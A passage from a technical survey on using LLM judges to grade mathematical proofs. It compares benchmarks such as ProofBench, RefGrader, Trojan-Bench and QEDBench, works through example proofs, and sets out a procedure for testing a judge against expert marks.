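The researchers also tested whether good marking helps to choose a good proof. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. For each problem, each grader picked the proof it rated highest.

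| How the proof was chosen | Average expert mark |
|---|---|
| o3 giving pass or fail | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Highest expert mark | 4.62 |

ProofGrader recovered 78% of the gap between the pass/fail grader and the experts. A pass/fail grader can't rank the proofs it passes against each other, or the ones it fails. In the researchers' example, experts gave 6 out of 7 to a solution to Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, but a pass/fail grader rejected it because of an incorrect inequality and a false side claim.

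The comparison slightly favors marks over pass/fail verdicts, because ProofGrader ran five times and repeating a pass/fail check can also break ties. Even the experts' choices averaged only 4.62, so for many problems there was no complete proof for o3 to select.

### Writing the marking scheme

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ProofBench marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. Each scheme lists checkpoints that earn marks, work that earns nothing, and deductions or caps. For Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the checkpoints are worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 marks. A solution with a flawed proof of the main lemma can get at most 5, and one that only tries specific examples gets nothing.

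A scheme in this style for the minimum of a² + b² when a + b = 2 might be:

- 1 mark for showing that a = b = 1 gives the value 2
- 6 marks for proving, by any method, that no permitted pair gives less
- nothing for asserting that a symmetric expression is smallest when its variables are equal

The solution that uses only symmetry gets 1 mark, and the version that adds convexity can get 7. A careless marking scheme that gave 3 marks for using the symmetry and 3 for finding a = b = 1 would give 6 to a solution that proves nothing.

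The ProofBench experts complained about this kind of checkpoint. Many of the early schemes gave marks for just stating a lemma or formula. Others divided the marks among the steps of the official solution and so missed partial progress by another route. On one problem, the human scheme based marks on how strong a bound contestants proved, while the generated one gave marks for steps of the official proof.

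In May 2025, *MathArena* (2025) called automated grading insufficient for proofs and used human experts. A year later, the MathArena team built an automatic grader for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad but had to revise most of the generated marking schemes by hand. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, small phrasing problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human marks. A model rewrote every proof in a standard format before marking, and people still reviewed every solution.

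The scheme's author also has to decide how strict to be. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) splits an instructor's scheme into individual criteria and marks under one of two policies. The strict policy follows the scheme closely, which suits an exam about rigour, while the liberal policy gives credit for valid ideas even when the notation or presentation is poor. A judge that applies one policy will appear biased to an expert who has the other in mind, even if neither has misread the proof.

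It helps to rank the grading materials in the prompt in case they conflict. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, reproduces a ProofBench grading prompt that puts the validity of the reasoning first, followed by the problem's own constraints, the marking scheme, and the reference solution. A valid proof can therefore get full marks without matching any checkpoint.

### RefGrader derives a scheme from several solutions

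To allow for proofs that take a different route from the official solution, Mahdavi and colleagues collected many solutions to each problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum. Their grader, RefGrader, runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and works in five steps:

1. It groups the reference solutions by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the candidate solution.
3. It breaks the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
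4. It distributes 7 marks among them.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate, including contradictions with the reference, and marks it under the new scheme.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the candidate solution, so the grader can reuse their results for every solution to the same problem.

The researchers tried two ways of weighting the marks. One gives more marks to ideas that are hard to think of, and the other gives marks for reaching an intermediate result by any method. They tested both on 90 proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro for IMO shortlist problems, and on MathArena's solutions to the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the mean absolute error, with quadratic weighted kappa in brackets.

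| What the grader did | MathArena solutions | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in one call, without references | 2.32 (0.36) | 1.76 (0.43) |
| Matched a reference, no scheme | 2.27 (0.42) | 1.58 (0.55) |
| Derived a scheme | 1.49 (0.67) | 1.26 (0.70) |
| Scheme weighted by difficulty of the idea | 1.33 (0.72) | 1.19 (0.72) |
| Scheme weighted by results reached | 1.26 (0.73) | 1.20 (0.71) |

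As in ProofBench, most of the improvement came from the scheme. Averaging repeated runs of the one-call grader did not produce the same gain, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. The gap between the last two rows is too small to show which weighting is better, and combining the two gave worse results than either alone.

The one-call grader did worse than giving every solution the same mark. Always giving the average mark would have produced a smaller error on both sets, 1.87 and 1.68. On the MathArena solutions, always giving the most common mark would have come within one mark of the experts 56% of the time, compared with 32% for the grader. The grader almost never gave a mark below 3.

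Yet it separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well. A simpler grader may therefore be enough for pass-or-fail grading, at least for mistakes like those Gemini 2.5 Pro makes without being prompted to make them. The scheme is mainly needed for partial credit.

Forum solutions can also be incomplete. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), which adapts the RefGrader method, first discards incomplete references. It also generates the groups and schemes only once per problem, so that all the models it compares are graded with the same scheme.

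### Trojan-Bench plants errors in correct proofs

ProofBench and RefGrader used mistakes that models had made on their own. Between January and April 2026, Ospanov and colleagues instead added errors to correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each copy, they drew a target mark at random and chose errors that should lower the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts then marked the results independently. The final set, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions.

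Logical gaps were the most common planted error, at 35%, followed by misapplied theorems at 23%. Calculation errors made up only 10%, so a checker that verifies just the calculations would miss most of the planted errors.

The researchers ran each judge 16 times per solution. This table gives the quadratic weighted kappa and bias of the most frequent mark in the Full setting (with a reference solution and marking scheme) and the Blind setting (with neither). The two DeepSeek models ran in their reasoning modes.

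| Judge | Kappa, Full | Kappa, Blind | Bias, Full | Bias, Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 | +1.81 | −0.31 |
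| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 | +3.04 | +1.27 |

No LLM grader reached 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the experts. Averaging the 16 marks instead of taking the most frequent one raised the best scores to 0.69 in the Full setting and 0.53 in the Blind setting. MABGrader, the researchers' own method of choosing among possible marks, also scored below 0.70.

Surprisingly, the bottom of the table shows several judges doing better with less information. Kimi K2.5 is the most extreme case. The experts gave 0 to one solution of Problem 6, about dividing up cupcakes. Without the reference solution and scheme, Kimi gave it an average of 0.69 and listed six major faults, starting with the definition of the graph that the whole argument depends on. With them, it gave 7 in all 16 attempts and called the same definition "a viable reformulation".

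Ospanov and colleagues think that weaker judges match the text against the marking scheme line by line. If the scheme awards marks for applying Hall's theorem and the solution mentions it, the judge awards the marks even if the solution applies the theorem to the wrong graph. They describe this as a problem of smaller models, which fits Qwen3-8B but not Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters.

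The design of the test probably exaggerates the effect. The flawed solutions are edited copies of the reference solution, so they match the scheme's wording unusually well. The judge also marks differently in the two settings, giving marks for each line of the scheme under the Full prompt and one overall mark under the Blind prompt. On ProofBench, where models wrote the proofs, a marking scheme helped all six judges, including the weak ones. These results suggest that a scheme usually helps, but that a judge of modest ability can miss a fatal error by following it. Testing the judge with and without the scheme will show whether this happens.

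The choice of proofs can greatly change a judge's score. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80 on ProofBench and 0.36 on Trojan-Bench, both with full materials. ProofBench has many proofs that are plainly worth 0, and a wide spread of marks makes a high kappa easier to reach. But the judge's typical error was also larger on Trojan-Bench, so the planted errors were in fact harder to mark.

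A model can also plant the errors. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 damage correct proofs to fit a target mark, and when experts marked 50 of the results, their marks agreed with the targets at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.78. This is an easy way to get flawed proofs for a trial, but judges scored about 0.07 higher on these than on the human-made ones, so a trial that uses only machine-planted errors will slightly overstate how well judges perform.

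### What a small test can show

Expert marking is expensive, so most tests are small. In the 100-proof example, the judge passed 14 of the 70 flawed proofs and 28 of the 30 correct ones. The 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 31% for its false-pass rate and 79% to 98% for its recall. These results rule out a false-pass rate as high as 50%, but the test is too small to distinguish a fairly good judge from a mediocre one.

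A judge that rejects all 30 flawed proofs in a test could still have a true false-pass rate of nearly 10%.

Kappa is no more precise. *Autorubric* reports a kappa of 0.435 for one of its chemistry questions, based on 256 verdicts, with an interval from 0.318 to 0.544. With 48 verdicts, a similar interval would be more than twice as wide. The 48 solutions in Trojan-Bench also contain less information than 48 unrelated proofs would, because they come from only six problems, and a judge that misunderstands one problem will probably mismark several solutions to it.

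So the order of the top four judges in the Trojan-Bench table means very little, and the table doesn't prove that any one of them is truly below 0.70. But the difference between 0.65 and 0.06 is far too large to be luck, and so is a mark of 7 in all 16 attempts to grade a solution worth 0. A small test can expose bad judges and find particular mistakes, which is useful before anyone relies on a grader, but it can't reliably certify good judges or rank close ones.

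### Testing a judge on one's own problems

Published sets such as ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench can help to draw up a shortlist of judges. A cheap judge is worth including, since *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best inexpensive open-weight judges matched frontier models on pass/fail agreement at 1–10% of the cost. But scores vary so much between sets that the final choice needs a trial on the proofs the judge will mark. The following procedure is one reasonable way to run it.

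1. Decide what counts as a pass, how strict the marking should be, and which error is worse. For a training reward or a claim to have solved an open problem, a false pass usually does more harm. For a student's exam, a false fail may be worse.

2. Collect proofs from the solvers whose work the judge will mark, and set some problems aside for tuning. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) insists that the items used to tune a judge must not appear in the test. Splitting by problem is safest, because two solutions to one problem share a marking scheme.

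3. Choose the test proofs at random. The same paper recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared. That is a minimum. To pin down a false-pass rate of around 20% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 flawed proofs, and to within 5 points about 250. If a random draw contains too few valid or flawed proofs, add some and report recall and the false-pass rate separately, since overall agreement and precision will no longer reflect normal use.

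4. Have two experts mark every test proof independently, without seeing the judge's marks. Record how well they agree before they discuss their differences. If they often disagree about what deserves a pass, the marking scheme needs work before any judge can be tested against it.

5. Use the tuning problems to write the prompt and correct the scheme. Try the judge with and without the scheme and the reference solution. Include a few valid proofs by unusual methods, and a few flawed ones that follow the reference closely, like those in Trojan-Bench.

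6. Fix the model version, prompt and scheme, then mark the test proofs once with the whole procedure. If that procedure takes the median of five runs, the test should as well. Changing the model version can move the results noticeably. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Gemini 2.5 gave the same proofs an average of 0.34 marks more than Gemini 3.1 did under the same schemes, which is why all the solvers in a comparison need the same judge.

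7. Write out the two-by-two table of passes and fails, and calculate the false-pass rate and recall with confidence intervals. For marks, calculate the mean absolute error, bias and quadratic weighted kappa. Put two baselines next to them, the agreement between the experts and the score of a grader that gives every proof the most common mark. If the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' is below 0.2, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises using the human marks alone, or improving the judge and testing it again on fresh proofs.

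8. Read every proof on which the judge and the experts disagree about the pass, and every one where their marks differ by 2 or more. Some of these will turn out to be the experts' mistakes or faults in the scheme. Correct the record, but don't adjust the prompt and then report the score on the same proofs, because they have now become tuning material.

The trial is worth repeating when the solver changes as well as when the judge does. A stronger solver makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its flawed proofs are harder to catch, and a false-pass rate measured on a weaker solver's proofs is likely to be too low.

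## How judges misgrade proofs

Knowing the common causes of disagreement makes it faster to review proofs that a judge and the experts grade differently. Judges overlook missing assumptions, identify a serious error but barely lower the mark, and give credit to text that proves nothing. They also mark down valid proofs for skipping easy steps. Some disagreements come from different grading standards rather than errors.

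### QEDBench

The largest set of such disagreements comes from *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), which contains 272 proof problems at upper-undergraduate and early graduate level, in ten fields from analysis to graph theory. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled any differences between them.

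The possible marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. The experts' template gives 0.9 for an oversight, such as leaving out a small edge case, and 0.75 for a small but genuine mistake. Seven LLM judges then marked the same proofs with the same problem-specific schemes. The table shows the results for three of them.

| Marker | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
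|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns.)

GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-pass rate of the seven judges, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. Of every 100 proofs it graded, it passed about 13 flawed ones and failed about 8 valid ones.

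The test put the judges at some disadvantage. Each had to return a bare number before explaining anything, and the prompt template has slots for the marking scheme and the solution but not for the problem. These conditions probably don't explain most of the leniency, though. Gonzalez and colleagues found that when judges could write a critique, they often identified serious flaws but still gave generous marks. Asking for a plain pass or fail didn't remove the leniency either.

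### Missing assumptions

One graph theory problem concerns the dual of a plane graph (a graph drawn without crossing edges). The dual has a vertex in each region of the original drawing, including the outside, and an edge across each original edge. It should have as many regions as the original has vertices.

That property holds only if the original graph is connected. For example, two separate triangles form a graph with 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions. Its dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, and since the dual is connected, Euler's formula gives it 2 + 6 − 3 = 5 regions instead of 6.

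All five solvers left out the assumption that the graph is connected, and the experts gave each of them 0.5. One LLM judge gave 0.9 and called the construction "mathematically sound". The construction was correct, since every edge borders the regions the solution named. But the judge didn't check where the proof used connectedness, and a proof that never uses a necessary assumption must contain a mistake.

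The opposite fault is assuming too much. A problem on cuts in graphs didn't say that the graph was finite, but several solvers assumed it was, some of them explicitly, and then argued by induction. The experts gave these proofs 0.25. A simpler theorem shows what can go wrong. If every vertex of a finite graph has at least two neighbours, the graph contains a cycle. The proof starts with a longest path. Its last vertex has another neighbour, which must already lie on the path, and the edge to it closes a cycle. The theorem is false for the infinite graph that joins every integer to the next one, where each vertex has two neighbours but there is no cycle. The proof fails at its first step because this graph has no longest path.

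The quickest way to find either fault is to list the problem's assumptions beside those the proof uses, then try a small example that satisfies one list but not the other. If a judge's comment includes praise for the proof's structure but no account of where each assumption is used, that is a reason to do this check by hand.

Judges may also mislabel this kind of error. On one topic in *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory questions, experts attributed the errors mainly to hallucination, while the LLM judge labelled the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The paper suggests this is because judges have trouble detecting subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

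### Errors the judge sees but doesn't count

A judge can also find the flaw and still give a high mark. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 224 exam answers by high-school students. In one question, a sequence has a₁ = t and aₙ₊₁ = 3Sₙ + 1, where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms, and students must find the t that makes the sequence geometric.

The student calculated a₂ = 3t + 1 and a₃ = 12t + 4. In a geometric sequence a₁a₃ = a₂², so t(12t + 4) = (3t + 1)², which gives t = 1 or t = −1/3. The second value makes a₂ zero, so the student answered t = 1.

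This proves that no value other than t = 1 can work, but not that t = 1 does, because a later term could break the pattern. The missing argument is short. Subtracting the rule for one term from the rule for the next gives aₙ₊₁ − aₙ = 3aₙ, so each term after the second is four times the one before. When t = 1, the second term is also four times the first. In the next part, the student summed 4ⁿ⁻¹ + n but dropped the first power of 4. The result gives 0 for n = 1, where the right value is 2.

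Gemini 3 Pro mentioned both faults and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5. Gemini deducted one mark out of seven for the missing proof.

In another answer, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x, and so worked with the wrong function for the rest of the question. Gemini classed this as a major error but gave credit for the later work, partly because the wrong function happened to have the right minimum. It awarded 11 out of 14, compared with the expert's 2.

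Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 answers that Gemini misgraded by at least two marks. In 26, the dispute was about how heavily to penalise an error. Another 20 involved gaps in logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. None involved a valid alternative method that the judge had failed to recognise.

University proofs show the same pattern. An analysis problem asked for a function g in Lᵖ, meaning that |g|ᵖ has a finite integral, that isn't in L^q for any other q. For p = 2, the function 1/(√x (1 − ln x)) on the interval from 0 to 1 meets only part of this requirement. Its square has integral 1, and higher powers have infinite integrals because they grow too fast near 0. But lower powers have finite integrals because the interval has finite length. To make those integrals infinite, the function also needs a tail that falls off slowly, such as 1/(√x (1 + ln x)) for x above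 1. One solver's function was wrong because it was also in L^q for every q below p. GPT-5.2 Pro identified this error and gave 0.5 for the part that worked.

Half marks for half a result may be reasonable, and 0.5 was still a fail. The mark for the sequence answer is a clearer error, because the judge had a marking scheme that required much larger deductions for the faults. A marker can find such cases by comparing the judge's comments with its marks. A high mark needs an explanation if the judge has commented that a required claim is unproved or that a key line is false. One of QEDBench's published comments appears under a mark of 0.9 but ends by recommending 0.75, which would be a fail.

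### Credit for text that proves nothing

Sometimes a solver timed out, and its "solution" was a copy of the question followed by an error message. The experts gave these 0. GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, and in one case the stated reason was that the solution included the correct problem and formatting. It also gave 0.25 to an argument that a packing problem is hard to compute, when the question was about minimum spanning trees.

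These undeserved points don't turn a fail into a pass, but they raise a model's average score, and in training they would reward the model for writing nothing. They are also easy to prevent. A program can catch error messages and very short answers before the judge sees them, and a trial of the judge can include a blank solution and a sound proof of the wrong theorem to check that both get 0.

More worryingly, judges may pass proofs because they look mathematical. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas, and correlated this with the judges' marks. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro, though the last could easily be chance. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in marks, so dense notation explains little of why Llama passed three quarters of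 the flawed proofs. The denser proofs might also have been better, which was also possible in the earlier attempts to predict verdicts from style. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence against that, because its marks agreed most closely with the experts' and did not rise with density.

Judges also showed little favouritism towards their own model families. After allowing for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness, Gemini gave proofs by its own family 0.033 more on the scale from 0 to 1. The figure was −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT and −0.014 for DeepSeek. For comparison, Llama's average mark was 0.106 above the experts'. Favouritism may be stronger elsewhere, since judges favoured their own solutions at the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

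### Proofs of false statements

Judges tend to treat the statement in the question as true. A minimum spanning tree is the set of edges with the smallest total weight that connects all the vertices of a graph. In one problem, solvers had to prove that this tree is unique exactly when two properties hold, but one direction of the claim is false.

If every cycle in a graph has a single most expensive edge, the minimum spanning tree is unique. The converse is false, though it sounds plausible. Suppose roads costing 1 each connect a hub to three towns, and roads costing 2 each connect the towns to one another. The minimum spanning tree is unique and consists of the three hub roads, but the three roads in the cycle through the towns tie for most expensive.

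DeepSeek-V3 probably gave too high a mark to a solution that rejected the false direction, even though it gave a bad reason for the marks it deducted. It scored the solution 0.75, taking marks off because the question had asked for a proof. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a judge penalising a solver for being right. But DeepSeek-V3 had also described as correct the claim that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. GPT-5 Pro, which also recognised that the original claim was false, "proved" this same equivalence, and the expert called it wrong and gave 0.25.

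If a judge deducts marks partly because "the question asked for a proof", a marker should test the statement to be proved on a few small cases before accepting the deduction.

### Fields where judges look generous or harsh

The judges' average error varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were 0.15 lower than the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower.

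Gonzalez and colleagues think that judges reward combinatorial arguments for looking rigorous, while in complex analysis they demand steps that a specialist would take for granted. Both explanations seem likely, but the difference between fields could arise even if a judge were equally good in all of them, for example if it passed 38% of flawed proofs and failed 9% of valid ones in each field.

| Share of proofs that are valid | Share the judge passes | Difference |
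|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | +24 points |
| 95% | 88% | −7 points |

The judge can wrongly pass only flawed proofs and wrongly fail only valid ones, so it looks generous in fields where most proofs are flawed and harsh where nearly all are valid. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote valid proofs for 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 for 9.1%, whereas the solvers were close to perfect in complex analysis. Comparing false-pass and false-fail rates within each field would show whether the judge is actually more lenient in some fields than in others.

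The samples are also small. The pass rates of 9.1%, 27.3% and 72.7% are all multiples of 1/11, which suggests there were only 11 combinatorics problems, or perhaps 22. Anyone using a judge to mark combinatorics should test it on combinatorics, but these figures are too rough to use for correcting its scores.

### Steps the reader could fill in

Judges that are too harsh often object to something the solver left out. Consider a proof that the fields ℚ(√3) and ℚ(√5) aren't isomorphic. An isomorphism would send √3 to some number a + b√5, with a and b rational, whose square is 3. Expanding the square gives a² + 5b² + 2ab√5 = 3, so either a or b is 0. That leaves 5b² = 3 or a² = 3, and neither has a rational solution.

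The proof doesn't explain why the square has to be 3. An isomorphism sends 1 to 1, so it sends 3, which is 1 + 1 + 1, to itself. A student in a first algebra course may have to write that down, while a researcher wouldn't. The human experts in QEDBench were sometimes strict about it too, and gave 0.75 to several proofs that used this fact without justification.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared grading by an LLM and by teaching assistants in a proof-based undergraduate course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a grader built from OpenAI's o3-mini each marked the same 30 submissions to an assignment's hardest proof question, which had five linked parts. They marked by choosing items from the course's marking scheme, and the o3-mini grader also had the instructor's solution. The table shows how often they chose the same item for the quality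 of the mathematics.

| Part | The two assistants | Graduate assistant and LLM |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96.7% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 73.3% |
| C | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| D | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| E | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| All parts | 86.7% | 67.3% |

On parts C and D, the assistants agreed with each other only slightly more often than the graduate assistant agreed with the LLM. Most of the overall gap comes from parts B and E.

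When the two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the LLM disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but chosen a lower item than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. Agreement was lowest on the last part, where the marker has to decide how far to forgive mistakes carried over from earlier parts.

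Gemini made the opposite error on the trigonometry answer, where it was too lenient. The two studies used different models, but also different marking conventions. The assistants were willing to forgive an early mistake, but the high-school marking scheme didn't allow that. A scheme should therefore specify how to mark the work that follows an early mistake, because a judge can't infer the local rule from the mathematics.

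A comment that asks for more explanation without naming a false statement often points to this kind of harshness. To check, a marker can try to fill in the missing step in a line or two, using what the course has already covered. This works for the isomorphism but not for the symmetry solution to the minimum of a² + b², which needs a further fact about the function.

The LLM's comments can be useful even when its mark is too low. Thirteen other assistants ranked feedback from different sources without knowing who had written it. When both human markers had commented, the assistants ranked the LLM's feedback first in 28 of 81 rankings, more often than any other option. When neither had commented, which usually meant that the work had no serious problem, the assistants slightly preferred to write their own feedback. They found the LLM's comments on correct proofs wordy.

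The study is small, and o3-mini was already old when the study appeared. Other work suggests that small judges, at least, are more often too lenient than too harsh. In *SLMJury* (2026), which also covers questions outside mathematics, 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small models were false passes. The models also failed some correct competition solutions that used unusual notation or methods.

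How harshly a judge grades also depends on the materials it is given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other judges that Ospanov and colleagues tested were too generous when given a marking scheme and reference solution, and slightly too harsh without them.

### Student work

Most tests of judges use proofs written by models. Mao and colleagues compared how the same judges graded 224 student answers and 224 model-written answers to the same 14 questions. The judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme throughout.

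| Judge | Exact mark, students | Two or more marks out, students | Two or more marks out, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker graded a sample of 50 student answers, gave the same mark as the first marker on 82% of them, and never differed by two marks. So the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

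A judge's accuracy on model-written proofs is therefore a poor guide to how it will mark a class. Gemini 3 Pro was more than twice as likely to be badly wrong about a student's proof as about a model's. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers prepared the students' answers. Software transcribed the handwriting and translated it into English. People and models checked the results, but a small error in a formula can change a mark.

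Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause of misgrading. When 72 answers that Gemini had marked badly were rewritten in a standard style with the same reasoning, it was still at least two marks out on 64 of them. Asking Gemini to verify the work before scoring raised the share of answers it marked badly from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% exact agreement even when shown two marked answers to the same question.

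Mao and colleagues suggest that students make mistakes that are hard for models to predict. At the points where answers went wrong, a small language model gave a much lower probability to the students' next steps than to the models' next steps. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a difference between two groups of answers. The evidence would be stronger if judges also did worse on the less predictable answers within the student group.

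In one of their cases, the judge filled in working that the student had left out. The student had established that one side of a triangle is 3, the opposite angle is 60° and the other two sides add up to 6. The student then wrote that "By the Law of Cosines" all three sides are 3, and gave the correct area. The missing algebra is 9 = a² + c² − ac = 36 − 3ac, so ac = 9, which together with a + c = 6 gives a = c = 3. Gemini awarded 14 out of 14 on the grounds that the student must have done this algebra. The expert gave 9, because the marking scheme required the working, a reason for rejecting one of the conditions offered, and a statement that the triangle is unique.

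### Error or difference of standard

Gemini correctly judged the triangle answer to be right, but its mark did not follow the scheme it had been given, which specified what the marks were for. Without a scheme, Gemini's mark would have been as reasonable as the expert's.

A judge and an expert can disagree about the proof itself or about how to mark it. If they disagree about whether a statement is true or follows from earlier ones, one of them has made a mistake, and a counterexample or a missing argument will show which. A stronger judge may fix this kind of disagreement. If they agree on what is missing but give different marks, they are applying different standards and need a clearer marking scheme.

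False-pass rates count both missed errors and disagreements over how much a proof must justify. One QEDBench problem asks for a proof that ℤ[x] and ℝ[x], the polynomials with integer and with real coefficients, aren't isomorphic as rings. An isomorphism pairs off the elements of the two rings, but ℤ[x] is countable and ℝ[x] isn't, so none exists. All five solvers used this argument and got 0.75. The expert called GPT-5 Pro's version the best and complained mainly that it gave no reference for the fact that the real numbers are uncountable. Since 0.75 is a fail, accepting any of the five proofs counts as a false pass, though many lecturers would have accepted them.

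Not all the failed proofs can have been this close to passing. The experts' average mark over all proofs was 0.795, and the 67.7% that passed got either 0.9 or 1. The failed proofs must therefore have averaged between 0.37 and 0.57, and many must have had serious faults. A difference in standards explains some of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38%, but probably not most of it.

The experts' marks weren't entirely consistent either. On a number theory problem, two solvers assumed the prime number theorem, which made the question pointless. Both received the same comment word for word, but one got 0.25 and the other 0.5. On a research-level problem about Venn diagrams, an expert wrote that a solution was wrong and still gave it 0.75.

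An algebra problem that Gonzalez and colleagues use as evidence against the judges may also be a question of standards. The experts said that the statement to be proved was false and gave two of the solutions 0 and 0.25, while nearly every judge gave 0.9. As the judges' comments describe it, the claim was that the quotient ring K[x, y]/(p) is an integral domain exactly when the polynomial p is irreducible. This holds for every p except 0. Dividing by 0 leaves K[x, y] itself, which is an integral domain, although 0 isn't irreducible. If that is the flaw the experts had in mind, most solvers missed a small edge case, for which the experts' own template allows 0.9. (One solver did make a worse mistake, claiming that every ideal of K[x, y] has a single generator.)

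Judges can also disagree with human markers because their scale lacks the marks people gave. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared human marking with a rule that passes a proof only if three cheap judges all pass it, and examined 121 disagreements in 1,000 cases. Of the 45 false passes, 32 were proofs that people had marked 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for such a proof, and 6 was a pass.

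GPT-5.5 then marked 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier marks. It agreed with the human experts on 22 and with the LLM judges on 18. The sample is small and GPT-5.5 is itself an LLM, but the result suggests that an expert's mark is not always right in a close case.

A formal proof can settle some disputes. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), a reply to QEDBench, argues that Lean can check any proof that someone has formalised, so judges need only decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Gonzalez and colleagues had considered and rejected Lean, partly because a model can prove a weaker or different statement and partly because models still struggled to write Lean at this level. Lean could show that the gap in the isomorphism proof can be filled, but not whether a first-year student should lose marks for leaving it open.

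### A stricter marking scheme

Stricter instructions, the obvious remedy for an overly generous judge, did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's grades closer to the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues wrote a second grading scheme for each problem that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, as a course might. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average error from 0.13 to 0.14. The table gives all seven judges' results under the stricter scheme.

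| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 graded both flawed and valid proofs more strictly than under the first scheme, passing about 20 fewer flawed proofs and failing about 35 more valid ones. Llama's grading barely changed.

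Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a judge's own standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions, and that better judges will need training instead of longer prompts. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts marked each proof only once, under the first scheme, so a judge that followed the stricter scheme perfectly would have moved away from the experts' marks. The comparison is also between two detailed schemes, so it doesn't conflict with the large gains other studies found when judges first received a scheme. The result does show that stricter instructions mostly changed the threshold for passing a proof, without making the judges much better at telling flawed proofs from valid ones.

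### Newer judges

Newer models avoid some of these errors. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* compared two judges on 90 proofs that people had also marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave partial credit to work that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 0, and was more reluctant to give full marks. The human marks were slightly closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's on every measure.

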